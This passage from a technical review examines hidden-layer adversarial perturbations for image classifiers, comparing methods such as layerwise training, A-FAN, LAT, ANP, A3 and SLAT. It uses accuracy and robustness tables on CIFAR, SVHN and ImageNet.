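Dropout is the natural rival, since it also disturbs hidden activations during training but does so at random. On VGG, Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa tested the two separately and together:

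| VGG accuracy | Neither | Dropout only | Perturbation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.1% | 92.5% | 92.7% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.8% | 70.5% | 72.3% | 73.1% |

On CIFAR-10 the two methods are about equally useful, and on CIFAR-100 the perturbations gain more than three times as much. The combined gains are almost exactly the sums of the separate ones, which suggests that the two regularise in different ways. (The text of the paper compares 70.5% with 73.1% to show that perturbation beats dropout on CIFAR-100, but the 73.1% network also had dropout. The fair comparison is with 72.3%.)

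Dropout is a weak baseline on residual networks. In *Wide Residual Networks*, it lowered the error of WRN-28-10 by only 0.11 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.40 on CIFAR-100, and it slightly raised the error of a smaller network on CIFAR-10. Batch normalisation already regularises these networks, so dropout helps less.

### Which layers to perturb

To see where the gain comes from, Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa perturbed VGG from the first layer up to successively deeper points, on CIFAR-10 with no augmentation or dropout. The unperturbed network reached 89.4% accuracy. Perturbing only the layers before the first pooling stage (where the network shrinks its feature maps) gave 89.5%. Extending the perturbation to the second, third, fourth and fifth pooling stages gave 89.62%, 90.24%, 91.1% and 91.3%.

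Almost all of the gain comes when the deeper layers are perturbed too, which agrees with the observation of Szegedy and colleagues about higher layers. But each step of this experiment also increases the number of perturbed layers, so we can't tell whether the gain depends on perturbing deep layers or on the total amount of perturbation. Perturbing only the deepest layers would have separated the two, and later work tried this.

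### What happens to robustness

Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa also tested several versions of the method on CIFAR-10 images altered by FGSM, again without augmentation or dropout. The columns below give accuracy at each strength of the pixel attack, where 0 means clean images.

| Training method | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.4 | 67.5 | 49.6 | 41.2 | 34.7 |
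| FGSM on the pixels | 88.7 | 86.4 | 84.1 | 81.4 | 77.1 |
| FGSM on hidden layers | 90.9 | 87.79 | 83.85 | 79.65 | 69.92 |
| Layerwise, previous batch's gradients | 91.2 | 87.95 | 83.84 | 79.11 | 68.37 |
| Layerwise, joint version | 91.5 | 86.07 | 81.38 | 75.72 | 64.76 |

On clean images, the layerwise network scores 91.2%, compared with 88.7% for the network trained with FGSM on pixels. At a perturbation strength of 0.1, the layerwise network scores 68.37%, far above the ordinary network's 34.7% but well below the pixel-trained network's 77.1%. That 8.7-point gap is substantial, although Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa describe the loss of robustness as marginal. Their description is accurate up to a strength of about 0.06, and at 0.02 the layerwise network is ahead.

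The method's central shortcut, using a stale gradient, does not appear to reduce clean accuracy. The third row of the table uses the correct gradient for each image, which takes extra computation, while the layerwise rows use the stale one. Clean accuracy differs by at most 0.6 points across these three rows, and no spread is reported, so ranking them would be unwise.

The table's evidence of robustness is much less certain, because FGSM is the only attack in it and a network that resists FGSM can still fail against PGD. This applies to both the pixel-trained and the layerwise network. The attack strengths are also hard to interpret, because the paper does not specify whether they refer to pixel values from 0 to 1 or to standardised pixels. A strength of 0.1 is about 26/255 on the first scale, more than three times the usual CIFAR budget, but closer to 6/255 on the second.

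Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa offer an explanation for the trade-off, based on a toy experiment. They trained a small fully connected network with two hidden layers on greyscale CIFAR-10 images and examined its Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output changes with each input. The Jacobian's singular values measure how strongly the network amplifies small changes to the image along a set of perpendicular directions. If only a few are large, the network is sensitive to a few kinds of change and barely responds to the rest.

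Ordinary training gave 39.5% accuracy, FGSM on the pixels 40.5% and layerwise training 43.3%. Both kinds of perturbation made the singular values decay faster than in the ordinary network. FGSM training shrank all of them, including the largest, while layerwise training left the largest mostly unchanged and strongly reduced only the smaller ones. The paper's explanation is that the leading directions carry the variation that separates classes, so a network that keeps them classifies clean images better, and one that suppresses them is harder to attack.

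The account fits the FGSM table, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from a network that has no convolutions and misclassifies more than half its test images, and pixel training raised clean accuracy in that network but lowered it in the larger one. Still, a related idea persists in later work. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) starts from the finding that adversarially trained models tend to lose accuracy on unaltered images, and cites the hypothesis that such training removes brittle but predictive features. Its method works in input space, restricting which pixel changes the attack may make so that training does not erase the meaningful parts of the image. The paper reports higher clean accuracy, with robust accuracy equal or better.

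### Later feature-level augmentation

Others soon modified the layerwise method. *Adversarial Noise Layer* (2018) presents a direct variant, which also adds crafted noise to intermediate activations, and a cheaper class-based version, both for the sake of accuracy on new images. (It abbreviates the earlier method as LAT, for layerwise adversarial training, which is a third meaning of those letters beside the two kinds of latent adversarial training.)

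The fullest later study is *Adversarial Feature Augmentation and Normalization for Visual Recognition* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021). Its method, A-FAN, computes a fresh gradient instead of using a stale one, and backpropagates only as far as the layer it perturbs. It then makes several perturbations of different strengths. For a single small gradient step, these are scaled copies of one another, so one partial backward pass is enough for all of them.

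A-FAN does not feed the perturbed activations straight to the rest of the network. It takes their mean and standard deviation, μ_adv and σ_adv, and imposes these on the clean activations:

f_mix = σ_adv · (f_clean − μ_clean) / σ_clean + μ_adv

An activation that was one standard deviation above the clean mean ends up one standard deviation above the perturbed mean, so the network receives the original pattern with shifted statistics. Training adds the losses on these mixed activations to the ordinary loss on the clean ones.

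Chen and colleagues raised the accuracy of ResNet-56 from 93.59% to 94.82% on CIFAR-10 and from 71.22% to 72.36% on CIFAR-100. Their baselines were much stronger than those of Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa, whose perturbed ResNet-56 reached 94.1% on CIFAR-10, half a point above Chen and colleagues' unperturbed one. On ImageNet, accuracy rose by 0.87 points for ResNet-18 (69.38% to 70.25%), 1.12 for ResNet-50 and 0.38 for ResNet-152. Chen and colleagues suggest that ResNet-152 gained least because it had little room to improve.

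They tuned these models on a held-out tenth of the training data. When they trained ResNet-50 on all of ImageNet, the baseline rose to 75.98% and A-FAN reached 76.63%, so the gain fell from 1.12 points to 0.65. The extra images alone had been worth 0.77 points to the baseline, a little more than the perturbations were. That is how one would expect a regulariser to behave, since it matters less as data becomes more plentiful. The results on object detection follow the same pattern: for a detector built on ResNet-50, the standard accuracy score rose by 1.42 points on the small Pascal VOC 2007 set but by 0.65 on COCO, which has more than ten times as much data. (The two scores are not computed in quite the same way. On the matching measure the COCO gain was 0.81.)

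Chen and colleagues also tested whether random noise works as well as adversarial perturbations, a comparison that Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa had only illustrated with a plot. On Pascal VOC 2007, they replaced the adversarial perturbations with Gaussian noise of the same size and kept everything else unchanged. The score was 73.91, compared with 73.96 for the baseline and 75.38 for A-FAN. In this experiment, the whole gain came from the direction of the perturbation, whereas random noise had given Miyato and colleagues' text classifier some of the benefit.

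The two studies reached different conclusions about where to perturb. Chen and colleagues got their best results by perturbing only the last block of the network, and accuracy dropped when they perturbed several blocks at once. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa got their best results by perturbing everything. The size of the perturbations or the choice of network may explain the difference, but neither study varied the two together. Both found that the early layers contribute little.

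The strength of the perturbation matters even more than where it is applied. With one gradient step, A-FAN raised ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet by 0.87 points. With three steps, accuracy fell 0.73 points below the baseline, and with five steps, 1.96 points below. Perturbations strong enough to seriously attack the hidden layer lower accuracy, much as pixel attacks do in input-space adversarial training.

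Chen and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 models with 20 steps of PGD on the pixels, at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. Under this attack, the ordinary network had 0.00% accuracy, A-FAN had 4.86%, and a network trained with PGD on pixels had 50.72%. A-FAN's perturbations are much weaker than that attack, so these results do not show what the layerwise network of 2017 would have scored. They do suggest that its 68.37% under FGSM is a poor guide to its accuracy under attacks with more than one step.

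The case for working in feature space then rests on cost. The natural competitor is AdvProp, which trains on altered pixels and keeps separate batch normalisation statistics for clean and altered images. For EfficientNet-B0, a compact ImageNet classifier, Chen and colleagues measured these figures:

| Method | Accuracy | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.00% | 2,628 s |
| AdvProp (pixels) | 77.60% | 13,352 s |
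| A-FAN (hidden layer) | 77.50% | 6,237 s |

Perturbing the hidden layer improves accuracy nearly as much as perturbing the pixels, in less than half the time. It still takes more than twice as long as ordinary training, and the gain is half a point of accuracy.

All these methods search for perturbations that raise the loss. *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (2026) argues that they miss the opposite case, where suppressing certain classes helps. The paper builds on techniques that adjust a classifier's final scores during training, such as label smoothing, which softens the target so the network isn't pushed to complete certainty. It proposes learning the perturbation instead of fixing its direction in advance, applying it at any hidden layer, and adapting the strategy to each layer.

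## Does hardening a hidden layer make an adversarially trained classifier more robust?

Adding a hidden-layer attack to the training of a classifier that already resists altered pixels makes it more robust, at least when the test attack is PGD. Hidden-layer perturbations alone do far less: Chen and colleagues' A-FAN network failed almost completely under PGD. In 2019, Kumari and colleagues started from classifiers that had already gone through pixel training and looked for weaknesses inside them. (The three lead authors contributed equally and their order changed between versions, so some later papers cite the work as Singh et al.)

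### Weak sub-networks inside robust classifiers

Kumari and colleagues started with networks trained with PGD on pixels, using the architectures and recipe of Mądry and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, this gave 87.25% clean accuracy, compared with 95.01% for ordinary training, and they reported 47.04% robust accuracy. They then split the network at several evenly spaced layers and ran PGD directly on the activations at each split.

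On every dataset, the sub-networks were easier to fool than the whole network. Accuracy generally fell as the split moved deeper and recovered somewhat in the last few layers before the class scores. An estimate of each sub-network's local Lipschitz constant, which measures how sharply its output changes near the data, was consistent with these results.

This finding depends on how far the attack may move the activations. Kumari and colleagues took the budget for layer i from real adversarial images:

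ε_i ∝ mean over x of ‖h_i(x) − h_i(x_adv)‖∞

To compute the budget, one attacks the pixels of an image, runs the clean and altered images through the first i layers, and records the largest change in any single activation. The first version of the paper sets the budget equal to the average of this number over many images. The published version makes the budget proportional to that average but doesn't give the constant.

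With this kind of budget, the network cannot weaken the attack just by scaling up its activations, because the displacement grows in proportion to them. At layer 0 the formula gives the pixel budget, since nearly every attacked image has at least one pixel at the limit.

At deeper layers, though, the formula allows the hidden attack larger changes than an altered image would make. Suppose a layer has 1,000 activations, and the altered image moves one of them by 0.5 and the others by 0.05 each. The max norm of this change is 0.5, so the hidden attack may move all 1,000 activations by that much. If the next layer gives them weights of equal size w, the altered image can shift a score by at most about 50w, while the hidden attack can shift it by 500w.

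For a typical image, the permitted region therefore contains the activations of the altered image, along with many that no altered image produces. A perfect search of that region would succeed on almost every image where the pixel attack does. With a constant of 1, the measurement was bound to show some loss of accuracy, so only the size of the loss is informative. It doesn't show whether a real image could exploit the weakness. The paper's Latent Attack, which searches for such images, did about as well as PGD. *LAFEAT*, a later paper, describes an attack through hidden features that lowered the accuracy of classifiers trained to resist PGD.

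### Fine-tuning against two attacks

Latent adversarial training (LAT), in the 2019 sense, fine-tunes the pixel-trained classifier against both kinds of attack. For each batch of images, the procedure is:

1. Run PGD on the pixels and compute the loss on the altered images, L_pixel.
2. Pass the clean images through h to get their activations at the chosen layer.
3. Set ε from the displacement formula.
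4. Run PGD on those clean activations, within ε, and compute the loss L_hidden = L(g(h(x) + δ), y).
5. Update all the weights to reduce ω · L_pixel + (1 − ω) · L_hidden.

The two attacks never combine, because the hidden attack starts from the clean activations. L_pixel trains the whole network on altered images, while L_hidden trains g on perturbed activations and h only on clean images. The best value of ω was 0.2, which by this formula gives the hidden attack four times the weight of the pixel attack.

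Kumari and colleagues fine-tuned for only one epoch on SVHN, two on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet whose classes they group into nine), and five on CIFAR-100.

The experiments compared LAT with two controls trained for the same number of extra epochs. One continued ordinary adversarial training, and the other followed the LAT procedure but replaced the attack on the hidden layer with Gaussian noise. The table gives robust accuracy, then clean accuracy. Robust accuracy is measured under 100 steps of PGD, with a budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other datasets.

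| Dataset | Robust: more adversarial training | Robust: feature noise | Robust: LAT | Clean: more adversarial training | Clean: feature noise | Clean: LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.19% | 46.41% | 53.04% | 87.27% | 87.31% | 87.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.21% | 21.86% | 26.41% | 60.38% | 60.27% | 60.94% |
| SVHN | 53.52% | 53.96% | 59.97% | 91.88% | 92.45% | 91.65% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 16.04% | 17.32% | 20.11% | 91.83% | 91.59% | 89.86% |
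| MNIST | 92.92% | 92.16% | 93.31% | 98.40% | 98.28% | 98.38% |

LAT gained 6.6 points of robust accuracy over the better control on CIFAR-10, 6.0 on SVHN, 4.2 on CIFAR-100 and 2.8 on Restricted ImageNet. It gained 0.4 on MNIST, where the starting network was already above 90%. The paper doesn't report the spread across runs, but the CIFAR-10 gain is 663 of the 10,000 test images, far more than chance would produce in a test set that size.

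Two more epochs of adversarial training raised the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under a 10-step attack only from 47.04% to 47.12%, so extra training time does not explain LAT's gain to 53.84%. Training with noise gave 46.99%. As in Chen and colleagues' experiments on clean accuracy, the gain depended on the direction of the perturbation.

The abstract also claims a minor improvement in test accuracy, but clean accuracy rose only on the two CIFAR datasets, by about half a point. It fell by two points on Restricted ImageNet (from 91.83% to 89.86%), by a quarter of a point on SVHN, and very slightly on MNIST. The paper's text also reports that LAT improved robustness on SVHN by 8 points, but its table supports a gain of at most 6.5.

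### How much the choice of layer matters

The table reports the best-performing layer for each dataset, which is layer 11 for CIFAR-10, 10 for SVHN, 7 for CIFAR-100 and Restricted ImageNet, and 2 for MNIST. The numbering is relative, so layer 11 is not the eleventh layer of the network. Kumari and colleagues plot how layer depth and ω affect test accuracy and do not mention a validation set, so they probably chose the layer, and perhaps ω, using the test results. Choosing the best of several runs by test score inflates the reported result.

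Their other CIFAR-10 experiments help show by how much. The paper does not specify which attack was used for the three variants below, but the 10-step PGD figures are the natural comparison.

| Fine-tuning method | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| More adversarial training | 47.12% | 87.27% |
| LAT, max-norm PGD at layer 11 | 53.84% | 87.80% |
| LAT, Euclidean-norm PGD at layer 11 | 53.46% | 88.02% |
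| LAT, random choice of layer 5, 7, 9 or 11 at each step | 53.50% | 87.31% |
| LAT, one-step attack (FGSM) at layer 11 | 48.83% | 87.26% |

(Both versions of the paper print the Euclidean figures in swapped order, as 88.02% adversarial and 53.46% test accuracy. No network of this kind has higher accuracy under attack than on clean images, so the table above corrects them.)

Choosing randomly among four layers kept nearly all of the gain in robustness, so picking the single best layer can't have contributed much on CIFAR-10. The four candidates may reflect earlier tuning, though, and there is no such check for the other datasets. The gain in clean accuracy disappeared with the random choice, which scored 87.31%, the same as the noise control. It seems safest to assume that LAT does not change clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

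When Kumari and colleagues used a fixed layer for fine-tuning, robustness rose with the layer's depth and then fell for the last few layers. They link this to their finding that the sub-networks became weaker with depth until the last few layers. By this explanation, fine-tuning helps most where the sub-network is weakest.

The one-step attack recovered only 1.7 of the 6.7 points, and the paper does not explain why. A single step may often miss the worst perturbation, so the sub-network would then learn to resist one that was never very harmful.

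Their description of ω is harder to interpret. They report that robustness increases with ω and then levels off, while clean accuracy starts to fall. In the printed algorithm, however, ω is the weight on the pixel loss, so ω = 1 would be ordinary adversarial training, which gained nothing. The description would fit better if ω were the weight on the hidden loss. The best setting of 0.2 would then give the hidden attack only a fifth of the total weight, making the method a much milder change to ordinary adversarial training than the printed algorithm implies.

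### Checks with other attacks

A network can look robust to PGD because its gradients mislead the attack, so Kumari and colleagues also ran two attacks on CIFAR-10 that never use the network's gradients. Both attacks had a larger budget of 12/255 and estimated which direction to perturb the image by querying the network many times and comparing its outputs.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 at 12/255 | Adversarial training | LAT |
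|---|---|---|
| Bandit attack | 25.64% | 35.37% |
| SPSA | 46.65% | 51.55% |

LAT also did better against adversarial images made for a separate adversarially trained network, over a range of budgets. These results are evidence against crude gradient masking, but they don't show how well the network would resist a gradient attack stronger than PGD. Croce and Hein later tested this by running AutoAttack on the same model.

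### Training with hidden noise from the start

In *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers for robustness without altering any pixels. Their method, ANP, resembles Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa's layerwise training, but takes gradients from the current batch instead of the previous one by running the same batch through the network k times.

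The noise r at each layer starts at zero. After each backward pass, the procedure updates the weights and also updates the noise:

r ← (1 − η) r + (ε/k) · g / ‖g‖

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's activations, and η shrinks the noise from earlier passes. Each pass adds a step of length ε/k, so the total noise r never exceeds ε. The next forward pass adds r just before the rectifier. Each backward pass computes the gradients for both the noise and the weights, so no separate attack is needed, though the batch still goes through the network k times. Results were much better with k = 3 than with k = 1.

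Liu and colleagues measured robustness on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, using PGD at 8/255. TRADES, in the table below, is a variant of input-space adversarial training that balances an accuracy loss against a separate penalty for lack of robustness.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.1% | 0.0% |
| ANP | 91.7% | 28.9% |
| PGD on pixels | 83.1% | 41.4% |
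| PGD on pixels + ANP | 82.0% | 44.3% |
| TRADES | 83.2% | 47.6% |
| TRADES + ANP | 82.1% | 49.8% |

ANP alone barely reduces clean accuracy, which is unusual for a method with any robustness to PGD, but it is still 12.5 points behind PGD training. Liu and colleagues say ANP has a significant advantage over other defences when the attacker knows the network, and concede a slight weakness to PGD only on ImageNet. They base their argument on other attacks, including a five-step attack under which ANP scored 43.5% and the PGD-trained network 41.9%. ANP's 28.9% is the relevant score, however, because an attacker may choose the most effective attack.

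Combining ANP with pixel training raises robust accuracy by 2.9 points, or 2.2 with TRADES, and lowers clean accuracy by 1.1 points in both cases. The robustness gain is less than half of LAT's on CIFAR-10, but the comparison is rough because the two papers used different networks.

ANP's clearest advantage is on common image corruptions such as blur, snow and random noise. On a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, its average error was 75.7% of the ordinary network's. The PGD-trained network's average error was 98.1% of the ordinary network's, so adversarial training on pixels barely helped.

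Liu and colleagues also tested Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa's layerwise method, which they too abbreviate as LAT. On FGSM images made for other networks, the layerwise ResNet-18 scored 45.8% and the ANP network 83.6%. The gap was smaller on VGG-16, at 75.8% against 82.8%. Attacks made without access to the target network are usually weak, so the ResNet-18 result casts doubt on the robustness that layerwise training seemed to offer in 2017.

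The two 2019 papers report conflicting results on depth. Liu and colleagues got their best results by perturbing only the first four layers of VGG-16. Perturbing more layers made the network less robust, and when they perturbed one layer at a time, robustness fell steadily as the perturbed layer got deeper. They measured this with FGSM, which gives only weak evidence of robustness. They offer a bound in which noise at an early layer can change the output more because it passes through every later weight matrix, but they write that the reasons for the pattern remain unclear.

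Two differences in method might explain the disagreement. ANP adds the same amount of noise at every layer, while LAT fits its budget to each layer, so attacks at the same depth are not equally strong in the two methods. ANP also has no pixel attack, and the closest it comes is perturbing the first layers. LAT already trains on altered pixels, so it may gain more from perturbing layers that pixel training leaves weak. Nobody has compared the two methods directly.

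*LADDER* (Zhou, 2023) moves latent features at right angles to a fitted decision boundary instead of along the gradient of the loss, and reports a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than competing methods on four image datasets.

### Rescaling activations

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module, A3, to a network that trains on PGD images in the usual way. A3 rescales a layer's activations to make a weaker and a stronger copy, without searching for harmful activations. Training uses the stronger copy as an example of what to avoid.

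The module first selects a subset of the channels (the separate feature maps in a convolutional layer) for each image, using a small table of learned weights. If s₁ is the total size of all the activations and s₂ the total for the selected channels, it computes

f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁)

The scale factor is f for the selected channels and 1 − f for the others. The weaker copy multiplies each channel by 1 minus its factor, and the stronger copy by 1 plus its factor. With s₁ = 1,000 and s₂ = 100, f is about 0.67. The weaker copy then multiplies the selected channels by 0.33 and the others by 0.67, while the stronger copy multiplies the selected channels by 1.67 and the others by 1.33.

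One added loss penalises the network when the weaker copy of an attacked image does worse than the stronger copy. A second pulls the weaker copy's class scores for the clean and attacked images together and pushes them away from the stronger copy's scores. Only the weaker copy is used at test time.

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Gonçalves and colleagues report accuracy under both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack, the strongest attack they ran. They also switched the module off in a network that had trained with it:

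| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training alone | 85.04% | 47.51% | 44.28% |
| Trained with A3, module off at test time | 85.11% | 48.87% | 46.72% |
| Trained with A3, module on | 84.37% | 57.01% | 47.28% |

The gain is 9.5 points under PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack. The middle row helps explain the difference. Rescaling the activations at test time adds 8.1 points under PGD but only 0.6 under AutoAttack, where training with the module accounts for the other 2.4. Most of the PGD gain therefore seems to come from making the loss harder for PGD to maximize, while the number of images that a better attack can alter successfully hardly changes.

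Gonçalves and colleagues checked for gradient masking. Accuracy fell when they gave the attack more steps or a larger budget, and the gradient-based parts of AutoAttack beat the part that uses only queries. A defence that masks its gradients severely would usually fail one of these checks. But a network can pass them and still have a milder form of the problem, as theirs does, since AutoAttack finds nearly ten points more failures on it than PGD.

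A3 raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.9 to 4.3 points across three datasets, two networks and three kinds of adversarial training. For the larger network, WideResNet-34-10, on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.18% to 51.62%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.57% to 86.64%.

The apparent effect of depth also depends on the attack used for evaluation. In ResNet-18, placing the module after the last block gives 57.01% accuracy under 100-step PGD, against 49.48% after the first. Under AutoAttack, the two positions are almost level, at 47.28% and 47.02%. In WideResNet-34-10, the middle block is marginally ahead of the last under AutoAttack. A poor position can still do harm, as placing the module after the first block of that network gave 42.55%, compared with 48.18% without any module.

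## Can a hidden-layer perturbation make cheap adversarial training reliable?

In Park and Lee's experiments, perturbing two early hidden layers along with the pixels stopped one-step adversarial training from collapsing and added about 4% to the training time. Their classifiers were still less robust than those trained with PGD. Later fast methods have closed most of that gap without perturbing hidden layers.

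The attack takes up most of the compute in PGD training. With seven steps, each batch needs eight forward and eight backward passes, compared with two of each for FGSM training and one of each for ordinary training. Training WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 took Park and Lee 383 minutes with seven-step PGD and 100.5 minutes with FGSM, close to the fourfold difference expected from the pass counts.

### How one-step training collapses

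Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named the way FGSM training tends to fail "catastrophic overfitting" in *Fast is better than free*. Partway through an apparently normal run, accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero. The network still classifies FGSM images correctly, sometimes more often than clean ones, so the training loss does not reveal the failure.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10 and saved the weights at short intervals. Accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, with most of the drop occurring over about 75 batches. Over one stretch of 100 batches, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

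The usual explanation is that the loss stops being locally linear. FGSM computes the gradient at the image and takes one full-length step, which finds the worst point only if the loss keeps rising all the way. Suppose that along this direction the loss is 0.5 at the image, 3 at a distance of 2/255 and 0.1 at 8/255. FGSM steps past the peak to the point where the loss is 0.1, so the image has little effect on training and the peak remains. PGD with steps of 2/255 reaches the peak on its first step and then stays near it.

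In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found that a collapsed network trained at 8/255 had high accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 6/255 but much lower accuracy at 2/255.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) measured the drop in linearity directly using gradient alignment, the cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. Gradient alignment is 1 if the loss is exactly linear, and during the collapse it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. After that, FGSM images barely raise the loss, so the network is in effect training on clean data and has little pressure to recover.

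Wong and colleagues addressed this by starting the FGSM step from a random point within the budget, but in longer runs this only delays the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that it moved from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead added a penalty for poor gradient alignment. This works better, but the extra gradient computations use up much of the time that one-step training saves.

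### Perturbing several layers with one backward pass

Park and Lee's method, SLAT (single-step latent adversarial training), takes all its perturbations from the one backward pass that FGSM already makes. At each chosen layer k, the perturbation is

δ_k = η_k · sign(∇_{h_k} L(f(x), y))

where h_k is the list of activations at layer k and η_k is the step size. Layer 0 is the image, so δ_0 is the ordinary FGSM perturbation. A second forward pass adds each δ_k when it reaches layer k, and the weight update uses the resulting loss. Unlike Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa's method, which reuses the previous batch's gradients, SLAT uses each image's own.

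In WRN-28-10, Park and Lee perturbed the pixels and the last layer in each of the first two layer groups, using a step of 8/255 for all of them. They tried steps from 0.6 to 1.0 times that size, and the largest gave the highest robust accuracy, so the best step may be larger than any they tested. The hidden-layer steps are also not scaled to the activations, so in principle the network could weaken their effect by enlarging its activations.

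### The penalty on feature gradients

Park and Lee argue that hidden-layer perturbations act as a penalty on the size of the loss gradient with respect to the hidden activations.

The first step is to estimate how far all the perturbations together move the last hidden layer. If J_k is the Jacobian of that layer with respect to layer k, the total movement is Σ_k J_k δ_k plus terms that shrink faster than the perturbations. This estimate assumes that the perturbations are small and that the second derivatives between layers (the Hessians) are finite. ReLUs meet the second condition except at zero, where their slope jumps.

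A first-order expansion of the loss then gives

L(perturbed) ≈ L(clean) + Σ_k ∇_{h_k} L · δ_k

Because δ_k has the same sign as the gradient in every entry, each product is positive, and the sum becomes

L(perturbed) ≈ L(clean) + Σ_k η_k ‖∇_{h_k} L‖₁

For example, a gradient of (0.5, −2, 0.1) and a step of 0.03 give a penalty of 0.03 × (0.5 + 2 + 0.1) = 0.078. Training on the perturbed activations therefore resembles ordinary training with a penalty on large feature gradients.

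Park and Lee then connect steepness to curvature. The error of a linear approximation depends mainly on the second-order term rᵀHr, where r is a small perturbation and H is the Hessian of the loss. They approximate H by g gᵀ, where g is the gradient, so the second-order term is about (r · g)², which cannot exceed ‖r‖₂² ‖g‖₁². By this argument, a small feature gradient makes the loss nearly linear, as a one-step attack requires.

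The argument is suggestive, but it has two gaps. First, the approximation of H ties curvature to slope, but at the bottom of a valley the slope is zero and the loss still curves. Second, the same expansion applies to plain FGSM training, where it gives a penalty of ε‖∇ₓL‖₁ on the pixel gradient, yet plain FGSM training collapses. Once the loss bends within the perturbation budget, the expansion no longer describes it, and the loss at the FGSM point can be low even where the gradient is steep. The derivation therefore describes SLAT while the loss is still close to linear, but cannot by itself show that the loss will stay close to linear.

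The measurements are more convincing. Averaged over four seeds, SLAT networks had smaller feature gradients at all three perturbed layers than networks trained with the other methods. Around CIFAR-10 images, the loss of SLAT networks was almost linear in the adversarial direction, while the loss of FGSM networks was strongly curved, with or without a random start.

### Results and training time

Park and Lee trained every method themselves on the same network with a pixel budget of 8/255, nearly always for 30 epochs. They tested with 50-step PGD from 10 random starts and with AutoAttack. Besides the CIFAR sets, they used Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64×64 photographs.

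The table includes two more fast methods. Free adversarial training runs each batch several times and uses every backward pass to update both the weights and the pixel perturbation. The checkpoint method looks for a suitable step length for each image instead of always taking the full step.

| Training method | Clean, CIFAR-10 | PGD, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack, Tiny ImageNet | Minutes, CIFAR-10 |
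|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 84.86% | 51.63% | 48.65% | 26.00% | 18.78% | 383.2 |
| FGSM + gradient alignment | 82.88% | 48.90% | 46.22% | 24.07% | 18.34% | 297.9 |
| Free | 76.57% | 44.15% | 41.02% | 18.67% | 6.06% | 119.4 |
| FGSM | 87.42% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 6.63% | 100.5 |
| FGSM, random start | 90.76% | 3.90% | 0.44% | 0.00% | 8.41% | 99.7 |
| FGSM, checkpoints | 89.32% | 40.83% | 39.38% | 0.09% | 5.26% | 121.4 |
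| SLAT | 85.91% | 47.06% | 44.62% | 23.02% | 16.38% | 104.6 |

SLAT is the only method in the table that takes about as much compute as FGSM and stays robust on all three datasets. Its spread across runs under AutoAttack was at most 0.16 points. Plain FGSM on Tiny ImageNet averaged 6.63% with a spread of 9.38 points, as one would expect if some runs collapsed and others did not.

Under AutoAttack, SLAT trails PGD training by 4.0 points on CIFAR-10, 3.0 on CIFAR-100 and 2.4 on Tiny ImageNet, so Park and Lee are generous in describing its performance as comparable. FGSM with gradient alignment also beats SLAT by one to two points on every dataset, but takes two to three times as long. SLAT has higher clean accuracy than both methods on CIFAR-10.

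The results for FGSM with a random start depend heavily on training length. Park and Lee reproduced its published robustness with the original setup, but that robustness collapsed when they extended training to 30 epochs.

### What the ablations isolate

Without the hidden perturbations, SLAT is plain FGSM training, which reached 0.01% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, and 3.09% with a 10% shorter step. Adding the perturbations raised accuracy to 47.06%. Adding them to FGSM with a random start raised it from 3.90% to 44.95%. The hidden perturbations therefore prevent the collapse in this setting.

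Every version of SLAT also perturbs the pixels, and Park and Lee report no run with hidden perturbations alone. Earlier results suggest that such a run would do much worse, since Liu and colleagues' hidden-noise method reached 28.9% accuracy under PGD, though on a different network.

Park and Lee also varied which groups of layers received the perturbations:

| Groups perturbed, in addition to the pixels | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
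|---|---|---|---|
| First and second (SLAT) | 85.91% | 47.06% | 44.62% |
| Third and fourth | 84.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| All four | 81.41% | 47.3% | 43.58% |

Perturbing only the deeper groups did not prevent the collapse, and perturbing all four lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points without improving robustness. Park and Lee conjecture that linearity matters most in the early layers because the part of the network above an early layer includes all the later layers.

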